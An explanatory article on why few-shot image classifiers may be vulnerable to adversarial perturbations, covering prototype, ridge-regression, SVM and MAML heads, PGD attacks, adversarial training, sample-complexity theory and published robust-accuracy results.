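# Adversarial vulnerability in few-shot learning: why classifiers built from a handful of examples are fragile

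## What is a few-shot classifier, and what does it mean to attack one?

Few-shot learning is a branch of machine learning that recognises new categories from very few labelled examples, usually between one and a few dozen per category. An ordinary image classifier learns a category from hundreds or thousands of labelled photographs. Few-shot learning is used when that many aren't available, such as when a species is rare, labels are costly, or new categories appear too often to collect a large set for each. A typical use is recognising a face from a few portraits.

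Researchers have studied adversarial vulnerability mainly in classifiers trained on plenty of data. A network that classifies ordinary photographs very accurately will often give a wrong answer when someone alters the pixels to cause an error, even if the change is too small for a person to notice.

A recurring claim in research on adversarial attacks and few-shot learning is that classifiers built from a handful of examples are easier to fool because they had so little to learn from. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) take this as a premise in *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*. The claim is plausible, but testing it requires a fairly exact idea of which part of such a classifier comes from the few examples and what counts as fooling it.

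### The task and the two bodies of data

Researchers describe a few-shot problem as an N-way K-shot task, meaning N new classes with K labelled examples of each. Take a 5-way 1-shot task. Someone supplies five labelled photographs, one each of a kestrel, a heron, an owl, a gull and a wren. These five make up the support set. More photographs then arrive without labels, each showing one of the five birds, and the classifier has to assign every one of them to a class. The unlabelled photographs are the queries. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support photographs instead of five. Guessing at random gets 20% of the queries right in both cases. (Some papers swap the letters N and K, or use them for other quantities.)

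Five photographs are too few to train a deep network. Simply retraining a model on them "would severely overfit", according to *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017). The model would fit those pictures and do badly on others. Few-shot methods therefore also train on a much larger set of labelled images of other things. The classes in this larger set are called base classes, and those in the few-shot task are called novel classes. The two groups do not overlap, so if kestrels appear in the test task, the earlier training had no kestrel class.

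The feature extractor carries over from base to novel classes. It is a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers (a feature vector), ideally so that images of the same class get similar vectors. A small classifier called the head then maps feature vectors to the N classes. In most methods, the support set determines only the head.

A few-shot classifier has plenty of data for training its feature extractor but very little for fitting its head. On miniImageNet, a common benchmark, the extractor can learn from 38,400 base-class images, while the head of a 1-shot task gets five. The head also works in a high-dimensional space, where it can go wrong in many ways. The network that Snell and colleagues used turns each miniImageNet picture into a feature vector with 1,600 entries. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) uses a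 network that produces 72,576, so five points have to fix the boundaries between five classes in a space of 72,576 dimensions.

### From support set to classifier

The simplest method is the prototypical network, or ProtoNet, of Snell and colleagues. Researchers still build on it; *IPEC* (2026) presents an improved variant. A prediction goes as follows. The extractor $f$ turns each support image into a feature vector. For each class $k$, the method averages the vectors of that class's K support images, and the average is the class's prototype:

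$$c_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

where $S_k$ stands for the support images of class $k$. In a 1-shot task there is nothing to average, and the prototype is the feature vector of the single photograph. The extractor then processes the query $x$ in the same way, and the head measures the squared distance from the query's vector to every prototype and converts the distances to probabilities:

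$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2)}$$

The nearest prototype gets the highest probability and supplies the answer.

Suppose feature vectors had only two entries, and the five photographs landed at (2, 0) for the kestrel, (0, 2) for the heron, (−2, 0) for the owl, (0, −2) for the gull and (3, 3) for the wren. A query photograph lands at (1.2, 0.6). Its squared distance is 1.0 to the kestrel, 3.4 to the heron and more than 8 to each of the others. The formula gives kestrel about 92%, heron about 8% and the rest almost nothing. The boundary between kestrel and heron is the line of points equally far from both, and its nearest point to the query is (0.9, 0.9), about 0.42 units away. An attacker who wants this query misread as a heron needs a change to the pixels that pushes the feature vector just past that point.

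That boundary is straight, and it remains linear in thousands of dimensions. Snell and colleagues show that the squared-distance rule is equivalent to a linear classifier with weights $2c_k$ and offset $-c_k^\top c_k$ for class $k$. All the curvature of the boundary in pixel space therefore comes from the extractor.

Researchers usually train the extractor by meta-learning. The algorithm picks a few base classes at random, splits some of their images into a mock support set and mock queries, builds the head from the mock support set, measures the error on the queries, and adjusts the extractor to reduce it. It repeats this for thousands of mock tasks, called episodes. The resulting extractor is suited to building classifiers from small support sets.

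Other heads can take the place of prototypes in the same scheme. R2-D2, from Bertinetto and colleagues, uses ridge regression. It stacks the support feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and in a second matrix $Y$ it marks the correct class of each with a 1 and the other classes with 0. It then looks for weights $W$ that bring $XW$ close to $Y$ without growing large, and the best choice has an exact formula:

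$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a fit to five points in so many dimensions would be close to arbitrary. In a 5-way 1-shot task, an algebraic identity reduces the computation to inverting a 5 × 5 matrix, so the algorithm can solve the problem again in every training episode.

*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) introduced MetaOptNet, which instead fits a support-vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundaries leave as wide a gap as possible between the classes. (The word "support" here has nothing to do with the support set.) Lee and colleagues prefer such heads to prototypes because the heads use negative examples. The kestrel's prototype depends only on kestrel photographs, whereas the kestrel weights in a support-vector or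 ridge-regression head also depend on photographs of the other four birds. A wide gap does not necessarily protect against attack, because it is a distance between feature vectors and does not by itself determine how large a change to the pixels would move a query across the boundary.

ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet all leave the extractor fixed once the novel task begins. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017, does not. Its training looks for a good starting point $\theta$ for all the weights of the network, and on a novel task every layer then takes a few ordinary training steps on the support set. *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (2018) gives the two updates in a form that, for a single task, comes down to

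$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{support}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{query}}(\theta')$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the right answers a low probability, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The first update (the inner loop) adapts the network to the support set. The second (the outer loop) moves the starting point so that the adapted network does better on queries. Because $\theta'$ depends on $\theta$, the second gradient must pass back through the first update, as *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, so training MAML takes a lot of computation. Under MAML, a handful of support images can alter the features as well as the head, and this difference is important for fragility.

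Plain transfer uses no simulated tasks. It trains one ordinary classifier on all the base classes, discards its final layer, and uses the support set to fit a new head to the remaining network. The robustness literature uses "fine-tuning" loosely for any of these ways of turning a support set into a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2020) applies the term even to computing prototypes by averaging.

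### The two benchmarks

Much of the research tests these methods on two collections of small colour photographs. miniImageNet contains 100 classes from the large ImageNet collection, each with 600 images of 84 × 84 pixels. CIFAR-FS, which Bertinetto and colleagues assembled from the older CIFAR-100 dataset, also has 100 classes of 600 images, but the images are only 32 × 32 pixels. Both are usually split into 64 classes for training, 16 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training), and 20 novel classes for testing.

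A test accuracy on these benchmarks is an average over many classifiers. The experimenter draws five of the 20 novel classes, draws a support set, builds a classifier and scores it on some queries, then repeats the process with a new classifier. Snell and colleagues averaged results from 600 such tasks on miniImageNet, and Bertinetto and colleagues from 10,000. The published margins of error are small because there are so many tasks, but they apply only to the average. A user with one support set gets one classifier, which may be much more or less accurate than that average. All the tasks also come from the same 20 classes, no matter how many the experimenter draws.

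### Altering a query

An attacker can interfere with a few-shot classifier by altering either the query or the support set. In a query attack, the classifier has already been built from an unaltered support set, and the attacker changes the image it is given to classify. Altering the support set instead, which is called support poisoning, produces a classifier that misjudges queries nobody has changed. Li and colleagues limit their problem to query attacks by an attacker who has no access to the support set. Most robustness figures for few-shot classifiers are also for query attacks, as are the definitions that follow.

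An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a natural one and should have the same label, but that the model misclassifies. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, defines how close it must be. For images, it usually limits the change to any single pixel value, written as $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change. The most common budget is 8/255. Digital images store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the range. The attacker may change every value by this much at once, and a miniImageNet picture has 21,168 values (3,072 for CIFAR-FS). The limit is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses it as such and leaves better measures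 of visual similarity to later work.

Within the budget the attacker looks for the change that raises the classifier's loss the most. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. With $x$ as the original query, $y$ as its true class and $S$ as the support set, each step computes

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_t, S, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so the attacker moves every value by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The clip operation then limits each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and the next step begins from the new image. The search starts from a random point near the original, and in the routine printed in the preprint of *Adversarially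 Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2019), it stops as soon as the predicted class is wrong. A cruder attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

The usual settings, from Mądry and colleagues, are a step size of 2/255, with 7 steps for attacks during training and 20 for a hard test. Other papers use different settings. Li and colleagues, for example, use a step size of 1/255 and increase the number of steps with the budget, which gives ten steps for a budget of 8/255. Two PGD results are therefore comparable only if they use the same budget, step size and number of steps.

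Because the formula contains the support set $S$, an attacker who uses it must know $S$ or at least have the finished head, though they cannot alter $S$. They also need all the weights of the extractor. Security researchers call this a white-box attack. An attacker without that knowledge can prepare the altered image on a different network and hope that it also works on the target, which is a black-box transfer attack.

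### Natural and robust accuracy

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered queries that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly on the same queries after an attack. Few-shot classifiers often have lower natural accuracy than classifiers trained on plenty of data, so comparing the damage an attack does to each requires the relative drop, which is natural accuracy minus robust accuracy, divided by natural accuracy. For example, a fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 50% to 25% are both relative drops of 50%.

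Under attack, robust accuracy in a 5-way task can fall below the 20% that guessing achieves, even to zero, because the attacker steers each query away from its correct class. Low fragility also means little when natural accuracy is close to chance. A classifier that answered "kestrel" to every query would score 20% before and after any attack, so its relative drop would be zero.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on how well the attack searches. PGD may miss a harmful change, so the true figure can be lower than the measured one but never higher. Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD comes close to the best that an attacker can do with gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and for each image it reached nearly the same loss every time. This is decent evidence, but it comes from classifiers of digits and small photographs that were trained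 on plenty of data.

### Training against attacks

The main defence is adversarial training: attack the training images, and teach the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the permitted change to an image $x$ with label $y$ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss on the altered images low. In practice, training alternates between the two. PGD alters a batch of training images, one gradient step updates the weights to reduce the loss on that batch, and PGD then alters the next batch using the updated network. With seven attack steps per batch, each weight update takes about eight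 gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

The average in that formula is over the images the model will have to classify, and adversarial training approximates it with a large training set from the same classes. In a few-shot task, there are only five or 25 images of the novel classes, and the large dataset contains only other classes. A defender can attack the base-class images while the extractor learns and then fit an ordinary head (robust transfer), attack the mock queries during meta-learning (adversarial querying), or attack the support images themselves while fitting the head.

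## Why should a boundary drawn from few examples be easier to cross?

A boundary fitted to a handful of examples is a rough estimate of the right one. The errors in that estimate may do little harm on ordinary queries, because they push in many unrelated directions and mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose a change to the input that makes them all add up. How much this matters depends on how many examples it takes to shrink the errors. In the best-known result on this question, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for one simple kind of data, high robust accuracy takes far more examples than high natural accuracy, no matter which algorithm does the learning.

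### Two Gaussian classes

The data in the theorem have two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Class +1 is centred at an unknown vector $\theta$ and class −1 at $-\theta$. Each input is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate of a class centre has size 1. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is in the same units and has no fixed relation to the 8/255 used in image benchmarks.

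Because the two classes mirror each other, an example of class −1 with its sign flipped is as informative as an example of class +1. The simplest learner therefore multiplies each of its $n$ examples by its label and takes the average:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier then assigns a query $x$ to class +1 if $\langle w, x\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is positive. This is the nearest-prototype rule of ProtoNet with prototypes $w$ and $-w$, applied to raw inputs instead of feature vectors.

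Schmidt and colleagues first show that if $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single example is enough to produce, with high probability, a classifier that errs on at most 1% of unaltered queries. In high dimensions, this bound allows the noise in each coordinate to be several times larger than the signal.

Robust accuracy costs more. The averaging learner reaches 99% robust accuracy once it has about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to a constant. In the version with explicit numbers, $64\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples suffice when $\sigma \le d^{1/4}/32$ and $\epsilon$ lies between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. The lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including non-linear ones and ones with unlimited computing power. It averages over centres $\theta$ whose coordinates come from a standard normal distribution, and it states that

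$$\text{if } n \le \frac{\epsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}, \text{ the expected robust error is at least } \tfrac12\Big(1-\tfrac1d\Big)$$

With $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, that threshold grows as $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor and constants. Below the threshold, no algorithm is noticeably more accurate under attack than a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is right half the time.

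### Why the lower bound covers every algorithm

The proof looks at the problem from the position of someone who has seen only the $n$ examples. Write $\bar z$ for the average of the $y_i x_i$. Given the examples, the expected position of the true centre is

$$\mu' = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$

Given only the examples, the next query from class +1 follows a Gaussian distribution centered at $\mu'$, and the next query from class −1 follows one of the same shape centered at $-\mu'$. If an attacker subtracts $\mu'$ from every query of class +1 and adds it to every query of class −1, both distributions become centered at zero and are identical. An altered query then contains no information about its class, so any rule misclassifies half of such queries on average.

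This attack is allowed only if no coordinate of $\mu'$ exceeds the budget $\epsilon$. Each coordinate of $\mu'$ is a normal variable with standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ such variables stays below $2\sqrt{2\log d}$ standard deviations with probability at least $1-1/d$. When $n$ is small compared with $\sigma^2$, the standard deviation is small and the whole shift fits within the budget. As $n$ grows, $\mu'$ approaches the true centre, whose coordinates are of size 1, and a small budget is no longer enough to cancel it.

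The attacker in this proof needs to know the examples and the class of the query, but not the classifier. One fixed shift per class works against any classifier that any algorithm builds from those examples. In a few-shot task, the equivalent attacker would know the support set but nothing about the head. The bound is stronger because this attacker knows less than a white-box attacker.

### How an attacker exploits estimation noise

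The lower bound shows that a learner with few examples is vulnerable to adversarial attack, but it doesn't show where an actual classifier goes wrong. A short calculation shows this for the averaging learner.

Take a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a query $x$ of class $y$. The classifier is right when its score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive. An attacker may shift each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, and the most damaging choice moves coordinate $i$ by $\epsilon$ against the sign of $y w_i$. Each coordinate then lowers the score by $\epsilon|w_i|$, so the attack lowers it in total by

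$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| = \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The query survives only if its score was larger than this to begin with. (For a linear classifier, the single step of the fast gradient sign method finds exactly this attack.)

Each weight of the averaging learner is the true value $\theta_i$ plus estimation noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. This noise has very different effects on the score and on the attack. In the score of an unaltered query, positive and negative errors largely cancel, and the average score stays at about $d$ however few examples there are. In the sum of absolute weights nothing cancels, because a weight that is wrong by −5 adds as much as one that is wrong by +5. When noise dominates, the average absolute weight is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the attacker gains about $0.8\,\epsilon\, d\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. That exceeds the average score of $d$ whenever

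$$n < 0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$$

Noise of size $d^{1/4}$ makes $\sigma^2$ equal to $\sqrt d$, which gives the theorem's rate of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. A learner with few examples gives every coordinate some weight, most of it wrong, and an attacker can exploit each of those errors.

### A worked example

Let $d = 10{,}000$, let every coordinate of $\theta$ equal 1, and let $\sigma = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. A single example gives weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. The score of an unaltered query averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. Zero is almost four standard deviations below that average, so natural accuracy is above 99.9%.

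The absolute weights average 4.07 and sum to about 40,700. By shifting each coordinate by 0.5, the attacker can lower every score by half that sum, about 20,300. The average score then drops from 10,000 to −10,300, four standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and robust accuracy is almost zero. If each coordinate instead moved up or down by 0.5 at random, the score would typically change by only about 255, about one-eightieth as much.

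With more examples the same calculation gives the following results. The number of examples is the total over both classes.

| Examples in all | Attacker's gain | Average score under attack | Standard deviation of score | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20,300 | −10,300 | 2,550 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 9,800 | 200 | 1,220 | nearly 100% | about 57% |
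| 10 | 7,530 | 2,470 | 940 | nearly 100% | 99.6% |
| 25 | 5,830 | 4,170 | 710 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If a learner knew $\theta$ exactly, an attack could lower its score by 5,000, from an average of 10,000 with a standard deviation of 500. A robust classifier therefore exists, and a learner with one example lacks only the data to find it. Natural accuracy is close to perfect in every row, so it does not show whether the learner has found a robust classifier.

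Which examples are drawn matters most near the crossover. With five examples, the average score under attack varies by about 195 from one set to another, so robust accuracy mostly falls between 50% and 63%. With ten examples, robust accuracy is reliably high.

These numbers describe the averaging learner, and the theorem's lower bound is too weak at this size to show that every other learner would fail too. Its threshold, $\epsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$, is 0.085 examples, so it doesn't rule out a better algorithm that is robust after one. If $\sigma$ stays at half of $d^{1/4}$ and $\epsilon$ at 0.5, the threshold reaches a single example only when inputs have about 3.8 million coordinates. The upper bound is also loose. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = \tfrac14$ it gives 400 examples, but the calculation above shows that one is enough under the low noise the bound assumes (a $\sigma$ of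 at most 0.31). The theorem describes how the need for data grows with dimension, but it can't be used to determine whether five photographs per class are enough for a given task.

### The same comparison on images

Schmidt and colleagues also looked for the effect in real data. They used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but it got only 47% of attacked test images right, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. Its robustness carried over to new images much less well than its ordinary accuracy did. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images.

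They then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house-number photographs, with more than 600,000 training images). Each subset had the same number of images from every class, and each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They trained against PGD with 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other two, and used 20 steps in every test. For each subset size and test budget, they plotted the best result over several training budgets and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same level of natural accuracy.

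That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier's robust accuracy can never exceed its natural accuracy. If both rise with more data, robust accuracy will always reach a given level later. The SVHN curves are better evidence because natural accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did, so the networks were still learning something from the later images that mattered only under attack. The gap in accuracy between attacked training images and attacked test images on CIFAR-10 also suggests that robustness takes more data.

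Both results come from networks that each learned features and boundaries from a single subset of the data, whereas a few-shot head starts with features that an extractor learned elsewhere. The experiments support the general idea that robustness takes more data, but they don't show how much of that applies to a head fitted to 25 feature vectors.

### Data on which robustness costs nothing extra

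The good results on MNIST are hard to explain if robustness always needs more data. Schmidt and colleagues explain them with a second model, in which every coordinate of an input is either +1 or −1. Each class has a template of +1s and −1s, and the two classes' templates are opposites. Each coordinate of an input matches its class template with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

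Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each with a 60% chance of matching the template, so that $\tau = 0.1$. A learner that compares new inputs with one stored example gets an average score of 400 with a standard deviation of about 98, so its natural accuracy is above 99.9%, as in the Gaussian case. But all 10,000 weights have absolute value 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can subtract 1,000 from the score and defeat the classifier completely. A linear classifier that knew the template would score 2,000 on average and withstand the same attack. The paper proves that when $\tau$ and the attack budget are both of order $d^{-1/4}$, any method for learning a linear classifier needs roughly $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand such an attack.

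A small non-linear step before classification removes the need for more examples. It replaces every positive coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1. Since the original coordinates are all +1 or −1, a change of less than 1 can't flip their signs, so this thresholding restores the original input exactly. The one-example classifier therefore keeps its natural accuracy under any perturbation budget below 1.

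The effect showed up in practice on MNIST, where replacing a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer significantly reduced the number of images it needed to become robust. Even when trained without adversarial examples, the thresholded network came close to the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the same layer made no significant difference. Ordinary photographs have many intermediate pixel values, and a threshold can't recover them. Thresholding is therefore unlikely to help on miniImageNet or CIFAR-FS, but the model is a counterexample to the claim that scarce data must always cause fragility. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness and similarly concluded that the number of examples a robust model needs depends on the dimension and distribution of the inputs.

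### How strict the demand is

The number of extra examples needed also depends on how large a perturbation the classifier must withstand. According to Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough for robust accuracy too when $\epsilon$ is at most $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 coordinates that limit is 0.025, but the averaging learner in the worked example does better than this guarantee. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attacker gains about 4,070, and a classifier built from one example keeps about 99% robust accuracy. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ its robust accuracy is almost zero, so robustness to small perturbations is poor evidence of robustness to larger ones.

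Another way to relax the requirement is to tolerate rare failures. Alexander Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), studies probabilistic robustness, which requires the classifier to be right under all but a small fraction of the permitted changes. The thesis shows that learning this property can take no more data than ordinary learning. In the worked example, a random change of 0.5 per coordinate moves the one-example classifier's score by about 255, far too little to change its answer on most queries, so the classifier passes the relaxed test after a single example. That may be the right test for protection against sensor noise or a smudged lens, but passing it offers no protection against an attacker who uses the gradient to find the one direction in which the classifier fails.

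*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares a robustly trained model with an ordinary one trained on the same data, and measures how much more loss the robust model has on unaltered inputs. In the setting it studies, more data can widen this gap. This doesn't contradict the idea that a boundary drawn from few examples is easier to cross, because the gap is measured without any attack.

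For Gaussian classes whose centres have the value $\mu_0$ in every coordinate, with noise $\sigma_0$, the outcome depends on the budget. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\mu_0$, the gap grows with every added example and approaches a fixed limit. If $\epsilon$ is smaller, the gap first grows and eventually shrinks to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that it grows at least as long as

$$n < \max\Big\{\tfrac32,\; 2\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon/\mu_0}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma_0}{\mu_0}\Big)^2$$

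With the values of the worked example, the right-hand side is 37.5, so the gap between robust and standard training would widen throughout the range from one example to a few dozen. The learner in this result differs from the averaging one (it caps the size of each weight and minimises a linear loss), and a gap in that loss need not appear as a gap in accuracy. The result suggests that someone who trains robustly on a small support set shouldn't expect a few more examples to restore the natural accuracy lost by doing so. It doesn't imply that extra examples make a classifier easier to fool.

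### Guarantees for every distribution

Two papers from the late summer of 2026 conclude that learning a robust classifier requires no more examples than learning an ordinary one, which seems to contradict the 2018 theorem. They use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, in which guarantees must hold for any data distribution. The number of examples needed depends on how rich the set of candidate classifiers is. This richness is usually measured by the VC dimension $v$, the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers of the kind above, $v$ equals $d$.

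Suppose some candidate makes no errors even under attack. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that on the order of

$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta}$$

examples then suffice to bring the robust error down to $\eta$ with probability $1-\delta$. Ordinary learning has the same requirement up to a constant. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtained this bound independently by a different method. They also covered the case in which no candidate is perfect, where $\eta^2$ takes the place of $\eta$ in the denominator and the requirement again matches that of ordinary learning. This was a large improvement. As recently as 2025, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) described the known bounds as exponential in the VC dimension.

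The two kinds of result are compatible because one concerns the worst distribution and the other a particular one. For linear classifiers on 10,000 coordinates, the PAC guarantee requires at least on the order of 10,000 examples, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian model is far easier than that worst case, since ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs on the order of $\sqrt d$, both well below 10,000. Hanneke and Shaeiri make the same distinction and cite the 2018 model's need for extra examples as established. A few-shot user has far fewer examples than the general guarantee requires, so it does not ensure either ordinary or robust accuracy, and the outcome depends on the distribution.

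Adversarial training corresponds formally to robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate classifier with the fewest errors on attacked training examples. A 2019 result that Montasser builds on shows that this can fail however many examples there are, even for some sets of candidates with a VC dimension of only 1. For those sets, any other method that must output one of the candidates also fails.

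Both papers propose voting as the remedy. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability one half, train a robust classifier on what remains, repeat this over different subsets, and let the resulting classifiers vote. Each classifier may have a weak spot near a given query, but the weak spots tend to lie in different places, so any one altered query fools only a minority of the voters. The proof is for large samples, whereas with five support images each voter would train on two or three. Neither paper tests the method on images, so it remains an idea for few-shot defence.

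### Learners that do not start from nothing

The 2018 lower bound assumes that the learner knows nothing about $\theta$ except what the $n$ examples reveal. Schmidt and colleagues note that an algorithm with prior information about the correct $\theta$ could succeed with less data. The pre-trained features of a few-shot classifier are prior information of this sort, although the attacker can also target them. Less data could also suffice if real images had much less noise than the model assumes.

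*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) extends the theory to learners with earlier training. It concerns in-context learning, in which a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) receives a few labelled examples as part of its input and classifies a new case without changing any weights. These examples, called demonstrations, serve as the support set. The transformer first trains on many tasks, each with two Gaussian classes, and then classifies cases from a new task. This setup is close to meta-learning, and it resembles a few-shot classifier much more than a learner with no earlier training does.

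In this model, if the earlier training is adversarial, the transformer can become an optimal robust learner that works from unaltered demonstrations. It still needs more demonstrations for robust prediction than for ordinary prediction to come equally close to the best achievable error. If the earlier training is ordinary, the transformer never reaches optimal robustness, even with unlimited training tasks and demonstrations.

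These proofs assume linear transformers to keep the analysis tractable, and the data are again Gaussian. Xiong and colleagues found that most formal work on data and robustness relies on synthetic distributions of this kind, whose assumptions are unrealistic for the datasets people use. The theory still leads to a prediction that can be tested on photographs. If attackers exploit estimation noise in the head, a 5-shot classifier should lose a smaller share of its accuracy than a 1-shot classifier built on the same extractor and attacked with the same budget.

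## Are few-shot classifiers measurably more fragile than data-rich ones?

The papers that researchers usually cite to show that few-shot classifiers are more fragile than data-rich ones did not measure the difference. Li and colleagues wrote in 2019 that deep models become easier to attack in the few-shot setting because they have so few examples to learn from. They cited a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues, but that theorem concerns learners with no earlier training. Li and colleagues' experiments included only 5-way 5-shot tasks, so they had no data-rich classifier for comparison.

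Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, write that current methods "suffer more severe attacks" in the few-shot setting because data for a robust boundary are scarce. They cite *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, in which Goldblum and colleagues tested only few-shot models and expected them to be vulnerable "similarly to classically trained classifiers", not more so. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) still states the claim in a single sentence with six references, at least one of which describes poisoning the support set instead of altering queries.

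Few-shot classifiers may still be more fragile than data-rich ones, but the evidence has to come from measurements taken for other purposes in these papers and from a few studies of other kinds of classifier.

### Undefended models fall to zero

Goldblum and colleagues attacked undefended few-shot models with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. On 5-shot miniImageNet, natural accuracy was 70.23% for ProtoNet, 73.02% for R2-D2 and 78.12% for MetaOptNet. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, the same three methods reached 79.66%, 82.81% and 84.11%. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.00% in all six cases. MAML's accuracy under attack on miniImageNet was 0.03% with either one or five examples per class.

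An undefended few-shot classifier therefore has no resistance at this budget. But a data-rich classifier that hasn't been trained against attacks also loses nearly all its accuracy at 8/255, so the result doesn't distinguish the two. Dong and colleagues say that deep networks are vulnerable even after training on massive amounts of labelled data. Suppose a few-shot classifier typically fails once the attacker can change each pixel value by 1/255, and a data-rich one at 3/255. The data-rich classifier would be three times as hard to fool, yet both would have a robust accuracy of about zero at 8/255.

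Li and colleagues used much smaller budgets to attack DN4, an undefended model, on 5-shot tasks. DN4 compares images by many local features instead of one vector per image. The table gives its accuracy under PGD.

| Budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | In steps of 1/255 | miniImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0 | 70.88% | 54.64% |
| 0.003 | 0.8 | 19.33% | 11.87% |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 2.33% | 1.90% |
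| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.80% | 0.62% |

The smallest budget, 0.003, is less than one brightness level of an ordinary digital image, yet the model lost 73% of its natural accuracy on miniImageNet and 78% on CIFAR-100. The true loss is probably greater, because Li and colleagues' rule for the number of PGD steps gives only about one step at 0.003, two at 0.007 and three at 0.01. At 0.003, the cruder fast gradient sign method reduced miniImageNet accuracy to 17.25%, slightly lower than PGD did, which suggests that the PGD search was too short. These results show that accuracy collapses even at small budgets, but again they include no data-rich model for comparison.

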